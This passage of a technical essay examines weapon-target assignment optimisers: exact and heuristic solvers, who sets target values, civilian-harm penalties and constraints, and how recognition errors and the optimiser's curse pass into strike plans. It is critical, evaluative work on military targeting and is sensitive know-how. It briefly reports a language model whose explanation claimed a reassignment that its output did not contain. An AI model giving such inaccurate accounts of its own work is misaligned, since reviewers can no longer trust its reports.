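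The figure of 3.9 also rests on two assumptions that a reviewer can question, and the software would report the same figure if either were wrong. The first is the success chance. If it is really 0.5, the plan for A, B and C is still the best one, but it leaves an expected 7.5. The second is that the interceptors fail independently, since multiplying their failure chances is valid only if they do. If the two sent at A rely on the same faulty radar track and always hit or miss together, the second interceptor adds nothing, and the plan leaves an expected 6.0.

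The formula is static, meaning it commits every weapon at once. In the dynamic version, the defender fires some weapons, observes the result and decides again. If there is time for a second shot, the defender can send one interceptor at each missile and keep the fourth for the most valuable missile that survives. This cuts the expected surviving value from 3.9 to about 2.6, and about a third of the time the fourth interceptor is not needed. A reviewer of a static plan should therefore ask whether there was time for a second shot.

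### Finding the best plan

Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, showed that a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently, would ordinarily come close to the right answer despite the multiplication in the formula. Ahuja and colleagues build on a result that Manne credited to the mathematician George Dantzig. Taking logarithms turns the product of failure chances into a sum, which is much easier to handle.

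In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Strictly, their result applies to the yes-or-no question of whether any plan leaves a surviving value no higher than a given figure. Anyone can check a proposed plan quickly by putting it into the formula, but no known method finds such a plan quickly in every case, and most mathematicians believe that none exists. Trying every plan would take too long, since 20 different weapons and 20 targets allow about 10²⁶ assignments even if every weapon has to fire.

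The proof concerns the worst cases, so Hosein and Athans's conclusion that the running time of any optimal algorithm must grow exponentially with the size of the problem is too pessimistic as a practical guide. Ahuja and colleagues report that no earlier exact method could solve problems with even 20 weapons and 20 targets, and that theirs solved problems with 80 of each. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, report handling 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and solving exactly in seconds some problems that used to take hours.

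Ahuja and colleagues used branch and bound. The algorithm splits the possible plans into groups and calculates a lower bound on the surviving value that any plan in each group could leave. If a group's bound is higher than the surviving value of the best plan found so far, the algorithm discards the whole group. In the three-missile example, every plan that fires no missile at A leaves at least 10, so once the algorithm has found a plan that leaves 3.9, it can discard all of those plans without examining them individually. When no groups remain, the best plan found is provably optimal. If the algorithm has to stop early, the remaining bounds show how far from the optimum its best plan could be.

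A genetic algorithm provides no such bound. It starts with a set of random plans, scores them, combines parts of the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats. It can handle almost any objective, including some too irregular for exact methods. But it is a heuristic, so it often finds good plans without proving them optimal. Bell Labs' *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile-defence programme, relied on heuristics because the problem is NP-complete. That reason is now weaker for the standard formula. An evaluator can at least run an exact solver on the same test problems and measure how far the heuristic falls short.

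### Who sets the values

The value of a target has no natural unit, and the search cannot reveal that someone set it wrongly, but a reviewer can find out how much the plan depends on it. In the three-missile example, the plan stays the same for any value of C between 1.8 and 10. Below 1.8, C gets no interceptor and B gets two. Above 10, C gets two and A only one. Staff therefore need not settle whether C is worth 3 or 5, but if they disagree over whether it is worth 1 or 5, their choice determines whether the place C is about to hit is defended. An evaluator should ask for these ranges along with the plan, and for a record of who set each value and when.

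It also matters whether staff assign values to the incoming missiles or to the places they threaten, a distinction that Hosein and Athans examine. Suppose two missiles are heading for a town valued at 10 and one for a depot valued at 6. Any missile that gets through destroys what it hits, and the defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success.

If staff assign values to the missiles, splitting the town's value of 10 equally between the two heading for it, the optimiser sends one interceptor at the missile heading for the depot and one at a missile heading for the town. The second interceptor is wasted, because the other missile destroys the town anyway. If staff assign values to the places instead, the best plan sends both interceptors at the missile heading for the depot. This saves an expected value of 5.46 but leaves the town undefended, while defending the town would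 save an expected 4.9. Raising the town's value from 10 to 12 would make defending the town the better plan.

Hosein and Athans call this preferential defence, and their list of assets includes population centres as well as military installations and harbours. It may sometimes be the right choice. But a commander should make the decision to abandon a town knowingly, and the software may show that decision only as a number in a settings file.

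Some objectives do not use target values. Nguyen and Miah (2014), of Defence Research and Development Canada, maximise the chance of stopping an entire raid. By that measure, it makes no difference which of the three missiles gets the fourth interceptor, because the chance of stopping all three is about 45% in each case. *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016) pursues three objectives at once. Software of this kind can show a fire control officer several plans, each better in one respect and worse in another, so that the officer makes the trade-off explicitly.

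### Where civilian harm enters

The textbook formula contains no term for civilian harm. Ahuja and colleagues list constraints that practical versions might add, such as limits on the number of weapons sent at one target, but none concerns civilians. An optimiser built on the formula alone would score two equally effective plans the same, even if one dropped debris on a crowded street. It is not publicly known whether this is true of Maven's asset ranking.

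Developers can add a penalty for harm. Suppose that engaging missile B would cause an expected three civilian casualties from debris. If the penalty is one point per casualty, the first interceptor sent at B gains 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2, and the software recommends firing. If it is two points, firing loses 1.8, and the software recommends not engaging B. Someone has to choose this penalty, which sets how much target value offsets each expected casualty. If staff raise B's value to 10, firing gains 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0 even at two points per casualty, so anyone who can edit target values can make them outweigh the penalty.

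A hard constraint rules out any plan whose expected harm exceeds a limit, whatever the value of the targets. Harm below the limit does not affect a plan's score. With a limit of three expected casualties, the optimiser will choose a plan with 2.9 expected casualties over one with none if the first scores 0.01 better. Developers can combine a constraint, to exclude the most harmful plans, with a penalty, to favour the less harmful of the rest. The reviewer should also check whether the limit applies to each engagement or to the whole plan, because a limit on each engagement allows total harm to grow with the number of engagements.

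Neither device applies the legal test of proportionality, because the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. The duty of precaution also requires attackers to choose means that avoid or minimise civilian harm, so an attack can stay under the limit and still be unlawful if a feasible alternative would have hurt fewer people. A constraint can still screen out some plans before a lawyer looks at them.

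Developers must also decide what to count as harm. *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* proposes two models for judging whether an operation is proportionate. Only one counts psychological damage to civilians, so the same operation could be proportionate under one model but not the other.

### Whether "do not engage" is a possible answer

In the standard formula, the "≤" sign allows the optimiser to keep weapons in reserve. Hosein and Athans use "=" instead, which forces it to assign every weapon. Even "≤" offers less protection than it appears to, because each extra interceptor lowers the surviving value a little and nothing in the objective rewards keeping one back. With ten interceptors against A, B and C, the optimiser would fire all ten, although the last would reduce the surviving value by only about 0.2.

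Holding fire can be the better choice when using a weapon has a cost. At a cost of 2.5 per interceptor, the optimiser fires one at each missile and keeps the fourth, because firing it would gain only 2.1. At a cost of 3, it also fires none at C.

A cost per weapon does not rule out firing at a track that nobody should attack. Giving the track a value of zero removes the reason to fire but does not forbid it, and the formula treats each track's identity as known. Some designs would fire anyway. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), a German Aerospace Center study, requires each interceptor to take exactly one target and, when there are enough interceptors, each target to receive at least one. With ten interceptors and ten targets, a track of no value would still get an interceptor. An evaluator can test for this by entering a scenario in which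 every track is off limits and checking whether the software can return an empty plan.

### Filtering before the search

One design separates the rules from the search. The first stage removes every weapon-target pairing that is infeasible or forbidden, for example because the weapon is out of range or the target lies in a no-fire zone. A genetic algorithm then searches the remaining pairings.

Canadian defence researchers have worked on both parts. The trade magazine Vanguard described a joint-fires project, due to finish in 2013, that involved scientists from Defence Research and Development Canada. It aimed to automate the choice of a ship, tank, aircraft or other source of fire, along with the checks against rules of engagement and no-fire zones. Nguyen and Miah combine a genetic algorithm with dynamic programming for the search. Dynamic programming solves a problem in stages, working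 backwards from the last. They say their method could improve the chance of stopping a whole raid by more than 30%, compared with firing salvos of a fixed size and checking the result after each. That figure comes from one modelled scenario, so it is weak evidence that the method would do better in general.

Filtering first has a clear advantage over a penalty, because a forbidden pairing stays excluded however high the target's value. A lawyer can also read the rules without understanding the genetic algorithm. But a filter that examines pairings one at a time cannot catch harm that builds up across a plan, and it will pass a pairing near a new hospital if nobody has updated the list of protected places. If the filter leaves a target with no permitted weapon, the software should report this rather than relax a rule, and a reviewer should confirm that it does.

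The filter's code needs testing too. According to Vanguard, experiments in the Canadian project found coding errors in a system already in operation. The measure of success also needs care, because the project expected "a much higher percentage of requests for fire being successfully executed", and a correct refusal counts as a failure by that measure.

### Learned optimisers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions by trial and error, usually in a simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) reports that a neural network trained this way can assign weapons to targets in a few milliseconds. At that speed, software can revise a plan repeatedly while the weapons are in flight. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weapons multiplied by the number of targets. Other researchers use graph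 networks, which represent weapons and targets as points joined by links. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider both approaches promising, but say the methods need large amounts of training data and produce results that are hard to interpret, which restricts their use where safety is critical.

A trained network does not provide the guarantee that branch and bound gives for the plan in front of the reviewer. The 2023 study rightly compares its network with an optimal benchmark, but it does so on simulated cases. Distribution shift can make those results misleading, as it can for a recognition model. Constraints are also less dependable, because a network that avoided forbidden pairings in training may still output one later unless separate code blocks it. If developers built the target values into the training, changing the value of a town requires retraining the network, whereas the user of an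 ordinary optimiser can change one number and rerun it.

Ordinary code can almost instantly score a network's plan with the formula, check it against every constraint and compare it with a greedy plan, but it cannot prove within a few milliseconds that no better plan exists. Whether the network's extra speed is worth losing that proof depends on the time available. Bertsimas and Paskov's results weaken the argument for learned methods when planners have seconds or minutes to spare, as they usually do with a list of ground targets.

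Language models are slower. Autenrieb and Ostermann gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a text listing distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities, and asked it to assign interceptors. Each answer took one to two seconds. In a two-dimensional simulation, ten interceptors stopped all ten targets, none of which manoeuvred. Established methods did about as well, including the Hungarian algorithm, which is guaranteed to find the best one-to-one matching when each pairing has a fixed score. Ten against ten is an easy problem for that algorithm, so the experiment gives no reason to expect language models to do better than established methods on hard problems. A newer language model might plan better, but it would still provide no bound on how far its plans fall short of the best possible one.

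Autenrieb and Ostermann say the main benefit of their method is that nobody has to set weights that balance distance against threat or priority. Yet they still supply threat levels and priorities in the prompt, and instruct the model to prefer short distances and protect important assets. The model still has to trade these off, and a reviewer can no longer see how much weight each one gets. They also describe the method as more interpretable, because the model can add a short explanation. In their sample response, the explanation mentions reassigning two interceptors, but the assignment is identical to the previous one. The sample is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to compare any explanation with the plan itself.

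The software rejects malformed or infeasible assignments, queries the model again, and switches to a classical solver after repeated errors. These checks don't measure the quality of a feasible plan, and one of the automatic repairs could hide a mistake. The code clips out-of-range target numbers to the permitted range, so if the model named a fourteenth target when there were only ten, the software could turn the answer into an order against the tenth. An evaluator should ask for such answers to be rejected and logged.

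## How recognition errors pass through optimisation into a strike plan

The standard formula for weapon-target assignment treats each target's identity as known. A variant in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) also subtracts the cost of the weapons fired, but has no term for the chance that a target has been misidentified. A recognition model estimates that chance, so developers have to decide whether and how the optimiser will use the estimate.

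### When a score becomes a label

In the simplest design, software compares each track's score with a threshold, labels any track that passes "hostile", and sends on the label without the score.

Missile C in the earlier three-missile example had a value of 4, and the optimiser assigned one interceptor to it. Suppose C is instead an uncertain track, hostile with probability 0.6 and otherwise an airliner, whose loss would be a harm of 100 on the same scale. If the threshold for labelling a track hostile is 0.5, the optimiser receives the label "hostile" and produces the same plan as before.

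To find out when hitting such a track is worthwhile, let p be the probability that it is hostile, V the value of destroying it if it is, and H the cost of destroying it if it is not. The expected value of a hit is

pV − (1 − p)H

which is above zero only if

p > H / (V + H)

This break-even probability is 100/104, or about 0.96. At 0.6, a hit has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 100 = −37.6. The interceptor hits 70% of the time, so firing it loses 26.3 on average. The software calculates a gain of 16.1 for the whole plan, but the plan has an expected loss of about 13, which is worse than firing nothing. Firing C's interceptor at missile B instead would give the plan an expected gain of about 14.6.

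The interceptor's chance of success does not affect the break-even probability, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. A more accurate interceptor therefore increases the expected loss from a mistaken engagement.

Developers might try to retain the score by multiplying the target's value by it, which would reduce C from 4 to 2.4. The software would still assign an interceptor to the airliner, because the first interceptor sent at C would add 1.68 to the plan's calculated value, more than the 1.26 from a second interceptor at B. The discount accounts for the chance that the shot achieves nothing, but not for the chance that it kills the people on board an airliner.

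The break-even probability also depends on the target's value. If staff raise V from 4 to 25, it falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so a change that appears to concern military priority also lowers the standard of identification. The break-even probability is also not a legal test. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies at a probability of 0.99.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, which a commander may need to know. In *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) consider systems in which a classifier passes its results to a second layer of software that reasons about what to do. The classifier might give a score near 0.5 both to an object that resembles many training examples from each of two classes and to an object that resembles no training example at all, although it has plenty of conflicting evidence about the first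 and almost no evidence about the second. Kaplan, who works at the US Army Research Laboratory, and his co-authors argue that both layers should preserve this difference and explain where the uncertainty comes from. If the classifier passes on only the label "hostile", the second layer receives neither the score nor any indication of how much evidence supports it.

### Overconfident scores

Passing the score to the optimiser helps only if the score is calibrated. Suppose the software correctly applies the break-even test to a track with a stated 0.97 probability of being hostile. The test gives 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 100 = +0.88, so the software recommends firing. If tracks with that score are hostile only 85% of the time, the expected value of a hit is 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 100 = −11.6.

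An error of 12 percentage points turns a small gain into a loss thirteen times as large. When the possible harm is far greater than the target's value, the decision depends on the top of the score range, where small errors matter most and evaluators have the fewest examples. Even a thousand labelled tracks with scores near 0.97 would establish the true rate only to within about one percentage point either way, which is more than the margin over the break-even point.

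Overconfidence can be much worse than in this example. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program performed well under perfect conditions, but after a subtle change it was right about 25% of the time, while its own estimate was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Air Force Times dates the case to 2021 and refers to "real conditions", but Defense One, which got the account from Simpson, describes a test.

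With the airliner's possible harm set at 100, a score of 0.90 would fail the break-even test anyway. If the possible harm were 20, the break-even probability would be 0.83, and a track scored at 0.90 would pass with an apparent value of +1.6. If only 25% of such identifications were correct, the real value would be −14. However, the Air Force figure covers only a recogniser and does not measure how its errors affected any later stage.

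### Why the top of a ranked list is overrated

An optimiser picks the candidates with the highest estimated value, and an estimate can be high because the candidate is good or because the estimate is wrong in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

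*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, is overestimated by zero or more on average. The truly best option has a true value at least as high as the chosen option's and an estimate no higher. The chosen option's overestimate must therefore be at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

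The more options there are, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate an option's value. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. If staff take the top ten from a list of 100 such options, those ten are overrated by roughly 1.75 standard deviations on average.

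Suppose each of 100 nominations has a true value of 50 points, and the estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 10. The ten highest estimates will average about 67.5. If the software subtracts 60 points from each for expected civilian harm, all ten strikes will probably seem justified, with an average net gain of about 7.5, even though the true net value of each is −10.

Selection also distorts estimates of harm. If an optimiser compares three ways of attacking a target and picks the one with the lowest estimated harm, that estimate will tend to be too low. A hard limit on expected casualties has a similar effect, because it lets through plans whose harm was underestimated.

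A threshold can favour overestimates even without any ranking. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns language models that revise their own set-up, works out the case of a single harmful proposal. In targeting terms, suppose a strike has a true net value of −10 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 10. The strike passes a threshold of zero about 16% of the time. When it does, the estimate is about 15 points too high on average, so a reviewer sees a value of around +5.

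### When the curse applies to targeting

The curse inflates the estimated value of the chosen option, but the choice itself may still be sound, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog run from Columbia University, points out. If every estimate is equally noisy and staff need only an order of priority, the top candidate is still the best bet. The inflated estimate becomes a problem when someone compares it with another quantity, such as expected harm, a break-even point or the expected loss from waiting for another image.

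Ranking is less reliable when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose all 100 nominations have a true value of 50, but half are scored from good, recent images and half from poor ones. The errors have a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 15 in the second. About eight of the poorly observed candidates will score above 65, and probably none of the well-observed ones will. The top of the list will then consist almost entirely of the candidates staff know least about.

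The effect is small if the candidates truly differ by much more than the noise. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values were evenly spaced. The original results contained a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Overrating as first published | Corrected overrating | Chance of choosing the best option |
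|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The gaps and the overrating are measured in standard deviations of the estimates. The correction matters in practice because the curse fades much more slowly than the 2006 figures suggested. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce those figures.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a more convenient formula for a long list. If scores and errors are normally distributed, a candidate's expected overrating is its distance above the average score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that is noise. If the top ten candidates score 17.5 points above average, they are overrated by about 8.8 points when half the variation is noise and by less than 2 when a tenth is. An evaluator can estimate the noise share by having two teams score the same candidates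 independently and measuring how far they disagree.

Several other situations weaken or remove the curse:

- The ranking follows fixed categories. If the commander's guidance puts every rocket launcher ahead of every lorry, there is no noisy estimate of value to select on, although the model can still confuse the two.
- The errors are shared. If one faulty assumption raises every score by ten points, the order is unchanged and selection adds nothing to the error. All the scores are still ten points too high.
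- Everything on the list gets the same treatment, so nobody is selecting.
- The scores are calibrated for the candidates in question. If tracks scored 0.97 really are hostile 97% of the time, choosing the tracks with the highest scores does not make those scores wrong.

The last case shows the difference between an unbiased estimate and a calibrated one. An estimate is unbiased if, among candidates with the same true value, the estimates average out to that value. It is calibrated if, among candidates with the same estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The optimiser selects candidates by their estimates, so only calibration protects against the bias that selection introduces. A vendor who says that the errors in a ranking score "average out to zero" has claimed only that the score is unbiased.

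The same problem affects claims about how much an optimiser improves on existing practice. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines ways to allocate a fixed number of equal-cost items to the best candidates on a list. When analysts use the same data to choose the candidates and to evaluate the choice, the usual estimate overstates what the choice will achieve. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviews 53 papers that claim gains from data-driven decisions and finds that most do not justify this kind of evaluation. Only seven mention whether the predictions were calibrated. The review adds that splitting the data in two is often not enough to fix the problem, and that simple statistical models may suffer more from it than complex ones, so using a plain scoring formula does not avoid it. Neither paper is about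 targeting, but a vendor who compares an optimised strike plan with a manual one, using the optimiser's own estimates for both, makes the same mistake.

### How errors compound and why agreement can mislead

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, for example detecting an object, classifying it, locating it, merging it with other intelligence and matching it to a weapon. If each stage is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Out of 1,000 candidates, about 226 would have an error in at least one stage.

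That calculation assumes that no later stage corrects an earlier mistake. It also needs rates that hold for the inputs each stage receives in the pipeline. For example, testing the locating stage on correctly identified launchers does not show how it performs on a crane lorry that the previous stage misclassified as a launcher.

Stages that share data do not fail independently. If fog causes every stage to fail on the same 5% of images, the whole chain is right 95% of the time. If no two stages ever fail on the same candidate, the figure is 75%. Overlapping errors therefore raise the chain's average accuracy above the 77% expected from independent failures, but they also cause many wrong identifications at once. Suppose one day in 20 is foggy and every identification made that day is wrong. A force that plans 100 strikes a day would have 19 days without errors and then 100 wrong targets in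 one day. Its average accuracy would be the same as if it made five errors every day.

Shared data also undermines corroboration, on which analysts rely when no single source is good enough. Suppose a source reports "launcher" for 90% of launchers and for 10% of other vehicles, and one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. Each independent report multiplies the odds by nine:

| Reports of "launcher" | Probability if the sources are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
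|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 45% | 8% |
| 3 | 88% | 8% |

Three records can repeat one source without anyone intending it. Suppose a model draws a box on an image, an analyst writes a report after seeing the box, and a clerk copies the report into a database. The report and the database entry don't corroborate the detection, because they would agree with it even if the box were wrong. Two models trained on the same labelled pictures may process an image differently but share the same gaps, so their agreement is some evidence, though weaker than the table's middle column suggests. A reviewer therefore needs to know where each item came from as well as how many there are.

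Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes current targeting systems similarly. In an interview about *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's joint report with Airwars, she said that these systems chain together algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws, and that the result is civilian casualties. The structure she describes matches the public record of Maven, but determining how much of the civilian harm comes from the chaining requires measurements of whole systems.

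### Measurements of error propagation

Researchers have measured error propagation mostly in civilian systems. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024), Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues studied software in which one classifier looks for security flaws in code, a second program tries to fix them, and a classifier checks the result. They collected 2,328 figures for recall, the share of real flaws that a classifier finds, from 115 publications. The figures ranged from 0.07 to 1.00 and averaged 0.74.

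A repair program can fix only the flaws that the classifier passes to it, so the share of all flaws repaired is the program's fix rate multiplied by the classifier's recall. When Mezzi and colleagues simulated this using published recall figures, a program with a nominal fix rate of 50% repaired between 3% and 50% of all flaws. They then applied the method to AIBugHunter, a real tool whose developers had tested its two parts separately. On 879 flawed samples, a recall of 0.86 would pass 756 to the repair program, which would fix 44% of them, or 333, equal to 38% of the original samples. After allowing for uncertainty about recall, the simulated share ranged from 3% to 47%.

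The low end of these ranges is a bound based on the worst classifiers in the literature, not a forecast. The simulation also makes the favourable assumption that the repair program never damages sound code. A 44% success rate measured only on correctly identified items has to be multiplied by the share of items identified correctly to give the success rate of the whole system, and the same reasoning applies to targeting.

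*NovaPlan* (2026) describes a robotics system that plans how to handle objects by generating video of the task and tracking the objects' movements. Its developers ran ten trials of each of three long tasks, saved the output of every stage, and attributed each failed action to the first stage whose output the next could not reliably use. Tracking objects in three dimensions failed 20.0% of the time, estimating depth 12.9%, and selecting among the generated plans 1.2%. Most of the trouble in this system started in perception. But thirty trials is a small sample, and the counting rule makes later stages look more reliable, because a fault there counts only if every earlier stage worked.

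A faulty plan may still look well formed. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) tested language models on simulated tasks in which one module interprets a goal and another works out the steps towards it. It compared running the modules separately with running them as a pipeline. The plans were executable about as often either way, but errors accumulated in the pipeline and reduced its performance. Software that checks only whether a strike plan is executable, such as whether each aircraft is in range and each weapon in stock, would likewise pass a plan built on a wrong label.

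The average size of the errors is a poor guide to the damage they do. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested a planning program that used a model of its surroundings, with noise added to the variable that determined its choice of goal. Out of 240 runs, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. The total prediction error did not predict which runs would fail. An accuracy figure for a targeting model counts each misidentification as one error, but confusing two types of rocket launcher may leave the strike plan unchanged, while mistaking a crane lorry for a launcher adds a target that should not be there.

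*EMPERROR* (2024), a study of self-driving cars, trained a model to imitate the mistakes of a real object detector, then fed the model's output to a driving program to test how well it coped. The model matched the detector's errors more closely than earlier models had. This matters because a driving program may tolerate random noise but still fail on the mistakes a detector actually makes.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, used a driving simulator to corrupt camera images or delete laser-scanner data at chosen moments. They distinguish primary errors, which a stage makes on good input, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. In their example, a poor image causes a missed detection, which then causes an error in locating the car. Bad input makes a later error more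 likely but not certain, and ordinary records do not show whether an error is primary or propagated. Most public data cover either single modules or whole vehicles, so researchers cannot use them to trace an error from one stage to the next. Pan and colleagues warn that reliability models that ignore propagation may underestimate the risk that the whole system fails. They also acknowledge doubts about how well simulated driving represents real roads.

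Targeting software is divided into parts in the same way, with several companies and agencies supplying them. Neumann and Singh call such arrangements algorithmic supply chains in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. The civilian experiments are good evidence that errors spread through chained systems and that testing each part separately can miss this. Their percentages do not apply to targeting, because a targeting pipeline has different sensors, human reviewers and an opponent trying to avoid recognition.

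### When a system's output returns as evidence

A pipeline can also learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct results. This can happen when a force uses AI to assess a strike afterwards. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists such assessment among the uses of military AI. Suppose a recognition model has labelled a crane lorry "rocket launcher", and the force then uses the same model to examine images taken before and after the strike. The model will probably label the lorry a launcher again in the earlier image and find no launcher in the later one. The software would then record a destroyed launcher, and the strike would count as a success in the statistics and would have removed most of the evidence that could correct the error.

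Under Mezzi and colleagues' formulas, this effect can be large even when the second check does not simply repeat the first. With 1,000 flawed pieces of code, the average recall of 0.74 and a fix rate of 50%, the first classifier finds 740 flaws and the repair program fixes 370 of them. A second check with the same recall misses about 96 of the 370 it failed to fix, so anyone who relies on that check will count 466 repairs instead of 370. The formula treats the two checks as independent, but a model that examines the same object twice tends to make the same mistake twice, so the real overcount could be larger.

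Recognition errors can also pass through training. Suppose a model flags 1,000 vehicles as launchers, of which 850 are launchers and 150 are crane lorries. Reviewers reject 50 of the lorries and approve everything else. If developers use the approvals as training labels, the new data contain 950 "launchers", 100 of which are lorries. The 50 rejections help the next version tell lorries from launchers, but the 100 wrong approvals train it to confuse them. Measuring the old model against the approvals also gives a precision of 95%, when the true figure is 85%.

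Launchers that the model misses never reach a reviewer, so they produce no labels. Retraining on approvals can raise the model's scores for the kinds of object it already flags without improving its detection of those it misses. If reviewers also become more willing to approve as the scores rise, each round of retraining makes the next set of labels less independent of the model.

Reusing reviewed output can be justified when the analyst adds something new, either by labelling an image without seeing the model's score or by using information from another sensor. An evaluator should ask who or what produced each training label and strike assessment, and whether that source could have disagreed with the model.

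### Records that are missing or out of date

Some errors begin before any model runs. If a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, the filter cannot flag it, the collateral damage estimate leaves out the patients, and the optimiser treats the site as ordinary. Each program may work as intended. Rerunning the pipeline would produce the same plan, and the reviewer would see no warning, because every check uses the same incomplete list. Only information from another source, such as a new image or a call to an aid agency, could reveal the clinic. RUSI attributes the strike on the school in Minab to faulty historical data and calls it a human error.

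An optimiser can make missing data about civilians more dangerous than it would be if planners chose targets at random. Suppose two depots each have a value of 6, and attacking either would cause three expected civilian casualties. The records show the homes beside the first depot but not those beside the second. To protect civilians, developers have the optimiser subtract one point for each casualty it predicts from the records. The first depot then scores 3 and the second scores 6, so the optimiser recommends striking the second, where the civilians are unrecorded.

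People can also fail to use a record that exists. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had decided that the military benefit outweighed the harm, but in the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present, mistaken civilians for fighters, or linked intelligence to the wrong place or person. These are mostly failures of human decision-making, so they do not show how much error software adds, but a pipeline that takes in the same intelligence will contain the same wrong links.

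Devitt and colleagues also discuss the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their positions and were on the no-strike list. The Afghan strike and most of those in Yemen were cases of dynamic targeting, where there may be too little time for the usual checks. Software could check the list in a fraction of a second, which is a reason to automate that step, provided the list is current and the coordinates match.

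The hospitals also displayed a red crescent, but the attackers failed to recognise it. A coloured marking may not stand out at all to a pilot using an infrared sensor. If the sensor does not record the emblem, a recognition model cannot recover it from the image, and the optimiser will receive no indication that the building is protected.

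## Ways to carry uncertainty through to the decision

In the airliner example, software replaced a 0.6 probability that track C was hostile with the label "hostile", and the optimiser then sent an interceptor against it. Engineers have several ways to keep such uncertainty in the calculation. Each corrects a particular error, and most fail when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

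### Probabilities instead of labels

The simplest remedy is to give the optimiser the probability along with the penalty for a mistake. The expected value of a hit on C is then −37.6, so the optimiser assigns no interceptors to C and two each to A and B.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that when an objective is linear in the unknown quantities, only their averages affect the best decision. The assignment formula is linear in the target values for any given plan, so the optimiser needs only their averages.

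A person deciding whether to wait for another image also needs to know how much evidence lies behind the 0.6. Kaplan and colleagues describe a network that replaces softmax with an amount of evidence for each class. The software adds one to each amount, then divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Evidence of 59 for "hostile" and 39 for "airliner" gives "hostile" a probability of 60/100, or 0.6. Evidence of 0.5 and 0 gives 1.5/2.5, also 0.6. A separate uncertainty figure, the number of classes divided by the same sum, is 0.02 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The optimiser should hold fire in both cases, but another image is much more likely to change the answer in the second.

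Passing on probabilities removes the error that the threshold introduced, but it does not correct an overconfident score, and someone still has to assign a numerical value to the loss of an airliner.

### Shrinking noisy scores

Shrinkage counters the optimiser's curse by pulling each estimate towards the average for its group:

adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

Here w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. In the earlier example of 100 nominations that all had a true value of 50, the variation was entirely noise, so w is zero and every estimate becomes 50. After subtracting 60 points for expected civilian harm, the software rejects the ten strikes that had seemed justified.

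Shrinkage can also change the order of a list. Suppose the true values have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 for good images and 15 for poor ones. Then w is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80 for good images and 100/(100 + 225) = 0.31 for poor ones. A candidate that scores 70 from a poor image falls to about 56, while one that scores 62 from a good image falls to about 60 and now ranks higher.

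Shrinkage depends on choosing the right average. If civilians have moved into a district, last month's average will pull their vehicles' scores up towards those of the military vehicles that used to be there. Shrinkage also doesn't correct errors that all the scores share, because those errors shift the average too. Staff should also apply shrinkage to estimates of harm, because selection distorts them as well.

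### A limit on the probability of a wrongful engagement

Developers can impose a chance constraint, which forbids any engagement in which the probability of a wrong identification exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1%, the constraint rules out engaging track C, which has a 40% chance of being an airliner. Unlike the break-even probability, the limit does not change when staff raise a target's value.

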